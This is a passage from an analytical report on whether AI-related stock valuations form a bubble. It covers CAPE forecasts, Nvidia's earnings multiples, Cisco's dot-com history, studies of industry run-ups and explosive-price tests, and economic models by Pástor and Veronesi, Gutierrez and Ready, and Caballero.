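Leger finds that CAPE has little power to predict returns over one to five years, but uses it to estimate that the S&P 500 will return 1.3% a year over the next sixteen, before inflation. At that rate $100 would grow to $123, compared with about $219 in Treasury bonds at today's yield. The estimate deserves some weight but not much confidence, because CAPE figures go back only to 1881. That allows about nine separate sixteen-year periods, and none of them included a rise in profits quite like this one.

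### Nvidia's many multiples

Published estimates of Nvidia's price-to-earnings multiple have ranged even more widely, from about 24 to about 41 earlier in 2026. Both figures could be correct for the same day if the higher one used past earnings and the lower one used forecast earnings about 70% higher. Both are now out of date because the share price has fallen and profits have grown.

| Date | Multiple | Earnings used | Source |
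|---|---|---|---|
| 8 November | 13 | Forecast | Duprey |
| 11 November | 12.1 | Forecast for the next twelve months | Zaidi |
| 20 November | 15 | Last four quarters | Phillips |
| 4 December | 9.2 | Forecast for the year ending January 2028 | EconoTimes |

The 9.2 figure is not directly comparable with the 12.1 because it uses earnings further in the future, which analysts expect to be much higher. At about $150 a share, Nvidia trades at 14 times its latest quarter's annualized earnings. By any of these measures, it is far cheaper than the comparable companies were in 2000.

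### Cisco after the dot-com boom

Cisco sold the equipment that directs internet traffic, so it held much the same position in the dot-com boom as Nvidia does in the AI boom. Its shares closed at a record $80.06 on 27 March 2000, valuing the company at about $555 billion, roughly 200 times its yearly profit.

Suppose Cisco's owners required a return of 9% a year and received all its profit in cash. To justify the share price, profit had to grow by about 34% a year for ten years and 4% a year afterwards. That growth would have raised profit from $2.7 billion in the 2000 financial year to about $50 billion in 2010. Actual profit in 2010 was $7.8 billion.

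The internet grew about as much as optimists had hoped, and Cisco remained a leading company. Between the 2000 and 2025 financial years, its profit almost quadrupled to $10.2 billion. Earnings per share grew faster, rising about sevenfold, because Cisco bought back many of its own shares. But the shares lost nearly 90% of their value by 2002 and didn't close above their old record until 10 December 2025. After inflation, they were then worth only about half as much as in 2000. Their price-to-earnings ratio had fallen from about 200 to about 31, which cancelled out 25 years of growth in earnings per share.

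Nvidia's owners can't lose money in quite the same way, because a multiple of 15 has much less room to fall. They are more exposed to a fall in profits like Cisco's in 2001. Orders fell sharply, and Cisco wrote off $2.2 billion of parts and equipment it couldn't sell, about a tenth of its yearly sales, and reported a loss for the year. Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are $390 billion, or 84% of its yearly sales at the present rate. If it had to write off a quarter of them, it would lose about four and a half months' profit.

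Anthropic's valuation looks much more like Cisco's. At $2.2 trillion, the company is worth about 32 times its yearly revenue, while Cisco was worth about 29 times its revenue at its peak. But Anthropic is growing far faster. Its revenue rose 47% in a single quarter, while Cisco's rose about 55% in all of its 2000 financial year.

### What followed earlier run-ups

One earlier boom can't show how often booms end badly. Partly in reply to Fama, Greenwood and colleagues looked for every US industry between 1928 and 2012 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 cases, and counted a crash if the industry's shares then fell by 40% or more from any point in the next two years.

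They repeated the exercise with smaller and larger run-ups, and with industries outside the US from 1987 to 2012.

| Run-up over two years | US cases | Crashed within two years | Average US return over the next two years, relative to the market | Cases abroad | Crashed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | +3% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | +1% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 0% | 107 | 50% |
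| 125% | 21 | 76% | −14% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | −10% | 51 | 67% |

In an average two-year period, a US industry had a 14% chance of a crash. After a 100% run-up, the chance was nearly four times as high. Industries with volatile shares crash more often anyway, but Greenwood and colleagues found that this explained only a modest part of the increase. The industries that had risen 100% also didn't boom often enough to offset the added crashes. Only 18% of them went on to beat Treasury bills by at least 40% over the next two years.

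Yet average returns after these run-ups were not reliably low. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42% on average over two years, while the 19 that didn't gained 46%. The overall average was therefore about zero, as was the market's in those periods. The lower averages after US run-ups of 125% and 150% could be due to chance. Abroad, industries that had risen 150% did 14% worse than their local markets, which is harder to attribute to chance.

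Betting against a run-up was also hard to time. In the cases that crashed, prices rose another 30% on average before peaking. Computer hardware shares met the criteria in March 1999 and more than doubled again over the next 17 months. Someone who sold them short then could have been ruined long before the crash. Health care shares met the criteria in April 1978 and rose another 70% over two years without crashing.

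The sample contains fewer independent cases than its size suggests. Judging by their dates, the 21 US crashes belong to about eight episodes, such as 1928–29 and the dot-com bust, which alone accounts for five crashes. Many of the 107 foreign cases come from the dot-com boom or the commodity boom of 2007–08, so they aren't all independent either.

Greenwood and colleagues then looked for features that separated run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Shares in the industries that crashed had become more volatile, more of the companies had issued shares, prices had risen more abruptly, and newer companies had gained more than older ones. These features also predicted low returns. Heavy trading did not distinguish the two groups because it was common in both, and sales growth did not distinguish them in the US. With so many features and so few cases, some were bound to look useful by chance,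 but at least five still predicted returns after a correction for this.

### AI shares by the same standard

By July, some chip shares had passed the 100% threshold, with AMD up 142% this year and Micron up 213%. The chip industry as a whole may not have passed it, because Greenwood and colleagues weighted companies by market value, and Nvidia, by far the largest, had gained only 10%. This matters because the historical chance of a crash is 20% for an industry that has beaten the market by 50 points and 53% for one that has beaten it by 100.

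By their definition, chip shares have nearly crashed already. On 4 December the Philadelphia chip index was 36% below its record of 22 June, and another fall of about 6% would put it 40% below. Nvidia's shares passed that mark in November. The historical rates don't give the chance of a further fall from here, because they are measured from the month an industry first met the criteria, not after it had already lost a third of its value.

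The warning signs are mixed. Chip shares have been extremely volatile, some rose very abruptly in the first half of the year, and companies including Alphabet have sold new shares. But some of the chip industry's biggest gains went to AMD and Micron, which have been listed for much longer than Nvidia, whereas newer companies usually led the gains before past crashes.

A crash would also not show whether prices in June were too high, as Greenwood and colleagues accept. Their evidence on average returns is more relevant to overpricing but weaker than their evidence on crashes.

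### How a test for explosive prices works

Economists have also looked for bubbles in the pattern of prices alone. They estimate how today's price depends on yesterday's:

xₜ = μ + δ × xₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Here x is the price, μ is a constant and u is the part of the price that yesterday's price doesn't explain. In practice the equation also includes recent price changes, to allow for short-term momentum. If δ is less than one, the price tends to return to an average level. If δ is one and μ is zero, the price is a random walk, in which each day's change is unpredictable. If δ is greater than one, the price is explosive, and any gap from its starting level tends to widen. With a δ of 1.01, a gap grows by 1% a day and doubles in about 70 trading days.

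A rational bubble would produce this pattern because the part of the price above fundamental value compounds, and over a long enough period this makes the whole price explosive, even if dividends grow slowly.

To date an episode, researchers estimate δ from the first part of the data, then add one day at a time and re-estimate it. The episode starts when the estimate rises far enough above one that a random walk would seldom produce it, and ends when it falls below a second threshold.

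Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu developed this method in 2011 and applied it to the Nasdaq of the 1990s. Their version assumes that the typical size of daily price moves stays the same. When shares become more volatile, a few large gains close together can look like the start of explosive growth.

### Sarkar and Wells's twelve companies

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, simulated random walks whose volatility changes over time and set the starting threshold at a level that only 10% of them exceeded. They also required a share to stay above the threshold for at least two months. They tested Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Tesla, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir, ASML and Micron.

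The corrected method found explosive prices at far fewer companies than the older one. For 2022 to 2026, the correction reduced the count from eleven of the twelve companies to six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. For 2018 to 2020, the older method found explosive prices at ten of the eleven companies it could test, and the corrected method found them only at Tesla.

| Company | Start of the main episode | End |
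|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | January 2024 | August 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | Still under way in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | Still under way in early 2026 |
| Micron | October 2025 | Still under way in early 2026 |

Sarkar and Wells found no lasting bubble in the shares of Microsoft, Apple or Amazon, and none in the Nasdaq index since 2020. Their test does detect a Nasdaq bubble from April 1995 to September 2000. If the test is reliable, today's boom, unlike the dot-com boom, is concentrated in a few companies.

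The paper emphasises Alphabet and TSMC, but the statistical evidence is strongest for Micron, the only company whose entire 95% confidence interval for δ lies above one. For most of the others, the interval includes one, so a random walk over the full period remains plausible.

The dates are also approximate. Elsewhere in the paper, Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's episode from November 2023 to September 2024. Their threshold for ending an episode is five times as high as the one for starting it, so an episode can end while the price still counts as explosive under the starting threshold. Nvidia's "collapse" was not a crash. Its shares reached $147 afterwards, in November 2024, up from roughly $18 in January 2023.

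With a 10% threshold, the test would also be expected to wrongly flag about one of the twelve shares if none were explosive. Six would be very unlikely by chance if the shares moved independently, but chip shares tend to rise and fall together, which makes chance harder to rule out. The test can also miss bubbles. In simulations where a bubble ran from 30% to 60% of the way through the data, it detected the start between 66% and 83% of the time, depending on how volatility behaved. That was better than the older method, but the test could still have missed a bubble in the Nasdaq, where it found none.

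### Explosive prices or explosive profits

The main objection is that an explosive price may follow explosive earnings. If a company's profit doubles every year for a few years, a fair price may rise just as fast.

The objection applies even to much slower growth. Sarkar and Wells multiply the number of trading days by the amount by which δ exceeds one, and the result must exceed about 0.69 after 1,000 trading days, or about four years. A price that rose smoothly by 19% a year would just reach that level. Real prices are noisy, which tends to lower the estimate of δ, so a share would need to rise faster. But many fairly priced companies have grown by more than 19% a year for four years.

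Nvidia's accounts support the objection. Its quarterly profit rose almost fourteenfold, from $1.4 billion in the quarter ending in January 2023 to $19.3 billion in the quarter ending in October 2024, while its share price rose about eightfold over nearly the same period. Investors were therefore paying less for each dollar of current profit by the end, whereas one would expect them to pay more if growing overvaluation had driven the price. Someone who bought at $147 in November 2024 paid less than 14 times Nvidia's current annual earnings per share.

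Sarkar and Wells don't answer this objection, because their test uses only prices. Nvidia's episode began around the earnings surprise of November 2023 and grew stronger after the results of February 2024, which they see as support for their dates. But a fairly valued share would also jump when profits turn out higher than expected.

A better test would apply the same method to earnings, or to the ratio of price to forecast earnings. Phillips, Wu and Yu did something similar for the 1990s and found that Nasdaq prices were explosive but dividends were not. For Nvidia today, such a test would probably find no bubble, because that ratio has fallen so far. Alphabet and Micron would be more interesting cases. Micron's profits have also soared, but memory chips have a long history of shortages followed by gluts, so a test that used only current earnings could miss an earnings bubble.

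### What each side treats as decisive

Tom Lee, head of research at the investment research firm Fundstrat, is among the optimists. In *2027 OUTLOOK (Lee)*, Lee (2026) forecasts that the S&P 500 will end 2027 at 8,900 and argues that its price-to-earnings multiple can rise. At its early-November multiple, the index would reach 8,900 only if analysts at the end of 2027 expected 2028 earnings of about $503, 18% more than they forecast for 2027. If earnings grew more slowly, reaching 8,900 would require a higher multiple, which Lee expects.

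Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that the AI boom differed from the dot-com boom because today's leading companies have earnings. That is true of Nvidia and the hyperscalers, but much less true of OpenAI. In April, Ben Snider of Goldman Sachs also relied on profits when he called the market close to fairly valued.

Leger takes a middle position. He treats CAPE as decisive for the long run and expects poor returns, but he doesn't predict a crash. He advises considering smaller US companies and foreign shares, which are cheaper. This fits the evidence on past run-ups fairly well, because high prices are a better reason to own fewer of the expensive shares than to bet on when they will fall.

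Grantham calls the US market a bubble because its price is so far above its long-term trend. The investor Michael Burry, famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, gives more weight to overbuilding. In November 2025 he compared Nvidia with Cisco and argued that the hyperscalers were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. The comparison with Cisco is a poor guide to Nvidia's valuation multiple, but it is more useful for judging Nvidia's orders because both companies' orders depended on customers' spending.

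Official bodies have mostly warned that prices could fall, without declaring a bubble. In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that share prices looked stretched, especially those of technology companies focused on AI, and that a sharp correction had become more likely. It emphasized CAPE and the share of the market's value that came from a few companies. Chip shares rose to a new record in June 2026 before falling, so an investor who sold them on the warning would have missed large gains.

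In the same month, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, said the AI boom could end in a bust like the one in 2000 but was unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies weren't paying for it with debt. That reason has become less convincing as technology companies have borrowed more.

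## Booms that can be rational and still end in a fall

Shares in a new technology have often soared and then crashed, even when the technology went on to succeed. The usual explanation is that investors became overexcited, but economists have also built models in which prices can rise and fall even when investors are rational. In one, the shares become riskier as the technology spreads, which pushes their prices down. In another, high share prices help companies fund the equipment that later justifies those prices, so a boom can fail simply because investors stop believing in it.

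### When success makes shares riskier

Pástor and Veronesi's earlier work used uncertainty about future profits to explain high share prices. Their 2009 paper, *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, also sought to explain why prices later fall. In announcing an award for the paper, FARFE suggested that the same pattern may be emerging in AI shares (*Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize*).

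The model works in four steps:

1. Someone invents a technology. Nobody knows how productive it is, and at first it is as likely to be worse than the existing technology as better.
2. A few small companies try it. The rest of the economy waits, because switching is expensive and irreversible.
3. Investors watch the small companies' profits and keep revising their estimate of the technology's productivity.
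4. On a fixed date, the whole economy switches if the estimated gain is large enough. Otherwise the technology survives on a small scale, as airships did.

The economy switches if

Estimated gain ≥ k/A + ½(γ − 1) × A × s²

Here k is the cost of switching, A is a little less than the number of years left to benefit, γ is people's aversion to risk, and s is the remaining uncertainty about the gain. On Pástor and Veronesi's baseline numbers, the technology must be expected to raise the yearly return on capital by about four percentage points. Only half a point of that covers the cost of switching, and the rest compensates people for the risk. At the outset, a new technology has only about a 2% chance of reaching that threshold.

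While only a few small companies use the technology, an investor can own a little of each and lose little if it fails. Once the whole economy depends on it, a failure would lower both people's incomes and the value of the shares. Investors want a higher return on shares that do badly when their own incomes fall, so the discount rate rises as widespread adoption becomes more likely.

Good news about the technology pulls the share price in two directions. A company with a required return of 9% and growth of 5% is worth 25 times next year's cash. If good news raises its growth to 5.5%, the price should rise to 28.6 times next year's cash. But if the same news also makes the risk so widespread that investors require 10%, the price falls to 22.2 times.

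The effect is strongest just before the decision. Suppose the decision is a month away and the chance of adoption is 50%. With the baseline numbers, news that raises the chance to 60% increases the small companies' expected cash by about 2%, but their shares fall by about 13%.

Investors in the model don't expect this fall. They always expect a fair return, and on average they get one. The boom and bust appear only in hindsight, because historians study the few technologies that the economy adopted. Those technologies had a long run of good news, which first raised prices and then made the risk widespread.

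Pástor and Veronesi found the pattern in two American episodes. Between 1997 and 2002 the Nasdaq's beta doubled and its volatility tripled. Both the Nasdaq and the index of older exchanges reached their lowest point in 2002. Railway shares fell further than others before and during 1857, after their beta had risen sharply. In the model, these would be the years when the economy adopted the internet and the railway. But the adoption dates are inferred largely from the share prices they are supposed to explain. A banking panic in 1857 could also have lowered prices and raised volatility by itself.

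### The ECB economists' forecast

Five economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) have applied this reasoning to AI. In *The AI boom*, a post on the bank's blog dated 17 August, Andersson, Breckenfelder and colleagues (2026) conclude that a correction in share prices is likely whether or not today's prices are rational. The post gives their own views, not the bank's.

In the rational scenario that Andersson and colleagues describe, investors pay high prices because AI's potential gains are enormous and uncertain. As AI spreads, investors can no longer avoid its risk by diversifying, so they demand a larger risk premium. This lowers prices even if profits hold steady, unless profits grow fast enough to outweigh the higher premium. In the over-optimistic scenario, overconfident investors push prices above what profits could justify, and prices fall more steeply when that confidence fades.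 Andersson and colleagues think nobody can know when a fall would come, and that prices could rise much further first.

They are particularly concerned about European savers. Households in the euro area have about €440 billion in US technology shares, often through cheap index funds, and may not realise how concentrated those funds are. If many investors withdrew their money at once, the funds would have to sell shares into a falling market. Central banks also have less room to cut interest rates, and governments less room to increase spending, than after the dot-com crash.

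Their main example of rational optimism is Nvidia. They say its share price has risen 20-fold since 2022 because investors saw a chance that it would become the next Google. Nvidia's earnings explain the rise at least as well, since its quarterly profit has grown more than 40-fold since January 2023.

The forecast also goes further than the model it relies on. Rational investors can't expect to lose money on average, because if they did, they would sell today. A fall can still be the most likely outcome if the possible gains are large enough. For example, a share with a 60% chance of falling 30% and a 40% chance of rising 80% has an expected gain of 14%. But in that case the likely fall comes from AI disappointing investors, not from AI succeeding. To predict a fall caused by AI's success, an economist has to be more confident than the market that the whole economy will adopt AI.

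### Gutierrez and Ready's objection

A more serious problem is that the fall in Pástor and Veronesi's model may come from a simplification. They solved one version in which the economy either adopts the technology completely or not at all, on a single date fixed in advance, and a more realistic version in which it can adopt the technology at any time. They reported that the two behave very similarly.

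In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) reran both versions using Pástor and Veronesi's code. With the fixed date, share prices rose and then fell. When the economy could choose the date, they rose steadily until adoption.

Pástor and Veronesi could miss the difference because they reported only the ratio of market value to book value for the version with free timing. That ratio rises and falls in both versions, but it can fall while shareholders gain. If a company's market value grows from $100 to $130 while its book value grows from $20 to $40, the ratio drops from 5 to 3.25 even though shareholders have gained 30%.

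Gutierrez and Ready explain why timing matters with an approximation:

log P ≈ w × log P(never) + (1 − w) × log P(now)

P(never) is the share's value if the economy could never adopt the technology, and P(now) is its value if the economy adopted the technology today. The weight w is the expected wait for adoption divided by the time left in the model, with "never" counted as waiting until the end. Adoption makes the risk widespread, so P(now) is much lower than P(never) for the same expected cash. On the baseline numbers, it is 83% lower in year eight. Good news can therefore cause a large fall only if it greatly shortens the expected wait.

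Good news about a technology can lower share prices if the date for deciding whether to adopt it is fixed. The baseline model runs for 30 years, and the decision comes in year eight. Just before the decision, raising the chance of adoption from 50% to 60% cuts the expected wait from 11 years to 8.8. If adoption can happen at any time, there is no last chance, and the hurdle falls as people learn more, so a technology that isn't quite good enough today will probably qualify soon. Good news then brings adoption forward a little at a time, and the extra risk enters the price gradually while rising profits keep pushing the price up.

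The result holds across the 16 combinations of assumptions that Gutierrez and Ready tested, including much higher and lower risk aversion. They found one exception, which combined extreme risk aversion with profits so erratic that half of any surprise disappears within six months. Even then, prices fell only for technologies at least four standard deviations better than people had expected, or about one in 30,000.

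They also looked in the data for the mechanism, which would make prices fall while profits were still improving. For the dot-com boom, they took the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest price-to-sales ratios at the end of 1996. When these shares collapsed, both actual and forecast returns on book value were falling too. For AI, they took the companies held by five AI funds and found that prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. Because about 70% of companies in one survey were already using AI, they think any shift in risk should have begun. They admit that nobody can measure the chance of economy-wide adoption precisely.

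### What remains of the forecast

Share prices since June 2026 fit Pástor and Veronesi's pattern better than the data Gutierrez and Ready had. Chip shares have fallen 36% while Nvidia's profits have kept growing. But the timing of the falls doesn't fit the model, in which good news about the technology lowers prices just before adoption. Nvidia's shares instead rose 8.74% in August on a strong revenue forecast, and chip shares fell in December on weak revenue at OpenAI. If the risk had spread beyond the technology industry, other companies' shares should have fallen too, but more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell on 4 December.

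AI also no longer fits Pástor and Veronesi's starting assumption that the companies using the new technology are too small to affect anyone's wealth until the economy adopts it. AI-related companies already make up nearly half of the S&P 500, so a diversified American investor has been exposed to their risk for some time. If that exposure alone could cause a crash, it probably would have done so earlier.

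A single political decision could still bring back something like the fixed date. If Congress were about to vote on whether companies could use a powerful new kind of model, a small change in the odds could settle the matter for the whole economy. Ordinary adoption happens company by company, which is much closer to free timing.

The ECB economists therefore have little support for the claim that a correction is likely even if AI succeeds and investors are rational. Their scenario in which investors are too optimistic is still possible, but it assumes that prices are too high, which is the point in dispute. The history of steep price rises is a better reason to expect a crash than the model is. Their advice to prepare is still sound, because European savers would lose money in a crash whatever caused it.

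### When share prices pay for the technology

In Pástor and Veronesi's model, share prices have no effect on whether the technology succeeds. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, by contrast, Ricardo Caballero (2026) argues that high valuations can fund the investment that justifies them, and that wealthy people's saving can support those valuations.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 to build and earns $5 a year for ever. If investors require a return of 6%, it is worth $83 and nobody builds it. If they require 4%, it is worth $125 and everybody wants to build. Now suppose that widespread building would make the owners richer and lead them to save more, and that the extra saving would lower the required return from 6% to 4%. Then either outcome can sustain itself. If investors expect a boom, they build, and the required return falls as they expected. If they don't expect one, they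 don't build, and the required return stays at 6%.

Caballero's model gives reasons why AI might work this way. Investment depends on q, the market value of equipment divided by the cost of replacing it:

Growth of capital = ψ × ln(q) − δ

Here ψ measures how strongly companies respond to valuations, and δ is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year. Companies build faster when valuations are higher.

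Normally each new machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many workers to use it. AI can do workers' tasks, so new AI equipment in effect also adds labor, and returns stop falling for a while. They start falling again when data, electricity or companies' ability to use AI runs short.

AI also moves income from workers to the owners of capital. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while owners save a larger share as they get richer. In the long run the required return is

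R = ρ/(1 + θ × W)

where W is the owners' wealth, ρ is their impatience and θ is the strength of their desire to hold wealth. As W rises, R falls, which makes a larger stock of equipment worth owning.

Together, these effects can give the economy two stable outcomes with the same technology. The table compares them using numbers from the July revision. Caballero chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to match the real economy.

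| | Low outcome | High outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of capital | 100 | 133 |
| Output | 100 | 111 |
| Wages | 100 | 104 |
| Workers' share of output | 67% | 62% |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Market value of equipment divided by replacement cost | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The last row is the same in both outcomes because once building has finished, companies need only enough incentive to replace what wears out. Valuations are high during the transition between the two outcomes.

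### From a rational boom to a useful mistake

In the January version, the economy can reach the high outcome without anyone being wrong. Investors become optimistic together and valuations jump. Companies build and begin to use AI, the owners grow richer and save more, and the required return falls. The people who paid the high prices get the return they required.

The boom can also collapse halfway without any bad news about the technology. If enough investors lose confidence, valuations drop, companies stop replacing worn-out equipment and the stock of capital shrinks. The owners never become rich enough to push the required return down. The economy returns to the low outcome, and the investors who sold turn out to be right. Caballero therefore called the high prices rational but fragile.

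In May, Caballero added that the high outcome can disappear if large government deficits absorb the owners' extra saving, lenders charge AI companies more, or equipment becomes obsolete faster. If AI is productive enough, the low outcome disappears instead, and a loss of confidence can no longer push the economy back to it.

By June, Caballero had revised the argument, finding that rational investors who start from the low outcome never pay enough to leave it. The high outcome is rational only once the economy has enough equipment to pass a threshold, and it gets that far only if investors expect an extra return that doesn't exist.

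In the July revision, investors start out too optimistic and lower their expectations as the extra return fails to appear. If companies build enough to pass the threshold before expectations fall too far, valuations still fall, but the equipment remains and the economy continues to the high outcome. Otherwise, valuations crash and the economy returns to the low outcome. The newest summary, which Caballero posted in the autumn, keeps this conclusion.

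The change matters for the bubble debate. In the January version, high prices could equal fundamental value as long as investors stayed confident. In the July version, buyers earn less than they expected even if the boom succeeds, so the prices they paid were too high for what the equipment earns. But Caballero notes that the same path could also describe a reasonable bet on an uncertain technology that turned out badly. Workers do better than owners in this version, because their wages never fall below the starting level, even after a crash.

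### How much depends on the assumptions

The durability of the equipment is the weakest point. In the July numbers, 5% of the equipment wears out each year, so 77% would be left after five years. Wachter and Wachter use 25% for AI capital, which would leave 24%. Power lines and buildings could outlast a crash, but most of the chips would not.

The high outcome is also fragile. With the July numbers, it disappears if the rate of wear rises from 5% to 5.2% a year and nothing else changes. Caballero could make it less fragile by assuming that the economy can use more AI, but nobody has measured how much it can use.

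Caballero's model also depends on the owners saving a larger share of their income as they get richer. If that share stayed constant, the model would normally have only one outcome. Caballero cites research showing that richer households do save more. But the model has no explicit risk, so it leaves out the equity premium. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the AI boom raises that premium by about three percentage points, which would work against the falling interest rate.

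Current interest rates can't settle the matter, because in the July version rates rise during the boom and fall only later. A Treasury yield of 5% fits the model, but it would fit a boom that is about to fail equally well. One of the threats Caballero listed in May is already visible, since investors want a larger premium on many hyperscalers' bonds than they did in 2025.

The comforting result for workers depends on the model's assumption that everyone keeps a job. The model also adds ordinary equipment alongside AI in just the right amount to stop wages falling. Caballero presented the January paper as an argument about what is possible, not as evidence that today's valuations are rational.

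### How long belief has to last

The models disagree about whether AI needs investors' faith at all.

| Model | Do valuations fall if AI succeeds? | What if investors lose faith early? |
|---|---|---|
| Pástor and Veronesi, fixed date | Usually, just before adoption | Prices fall, but the technology is unaffected |
| Pástor and Veronesi, free timing | Share prices usually keep rising | Prices fall, but the technology is unaffected |
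| Caballero, January | Yes, gradually, as building slows | Building stops and the boom fails |
| Caballero, July | Yes, when investors learn the truth | The boom fails unless it has passed the threshold |

Only Caballero's versions support the claim that belief must last for years. With the July numbers, capital has to grow by 11% to reach the threshold, and the owners fund that growth by consuming less. Even if they consumed almost nothing, capital could grow by only about 2.5% a year, so the belief has to last at least four years.

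A boom can succeed without investors being certain, or even very optimistic. A belief in an extra return of 0.3 percentage points a year would be enough if it never faded. A belief that fades has to start higher. In Caballero's two examples, investors begin by expecting an extra five percentage points a year. The boom succeeds when that expectation would take 20 years to halve, and fails when it would take one year.

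These numbers are not a forecast for AI. On the same assumptions, valuations can never rise more than about 7% above normal, but chip shares have fallen 36% since June. Companies also respond to valuations much more slowly than in the model. After four months of falling chip shares, Amazon and Alphabet still told investors in October that they would spend more next year. They have signed contracts for years ahead and pay for much of their equipment with cash from older businesses.

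OpenAI is more exposed, because it needs investors' money to cover its losses. It was already struggling to raise $20 billion in the autumn. CoreWeave and other specialists similarly depend on lenders and suppliers. A loss of confidence would probably stop these companies from building long before it stopped Amazon, and their cancelled orders would hurt the chipmakers.
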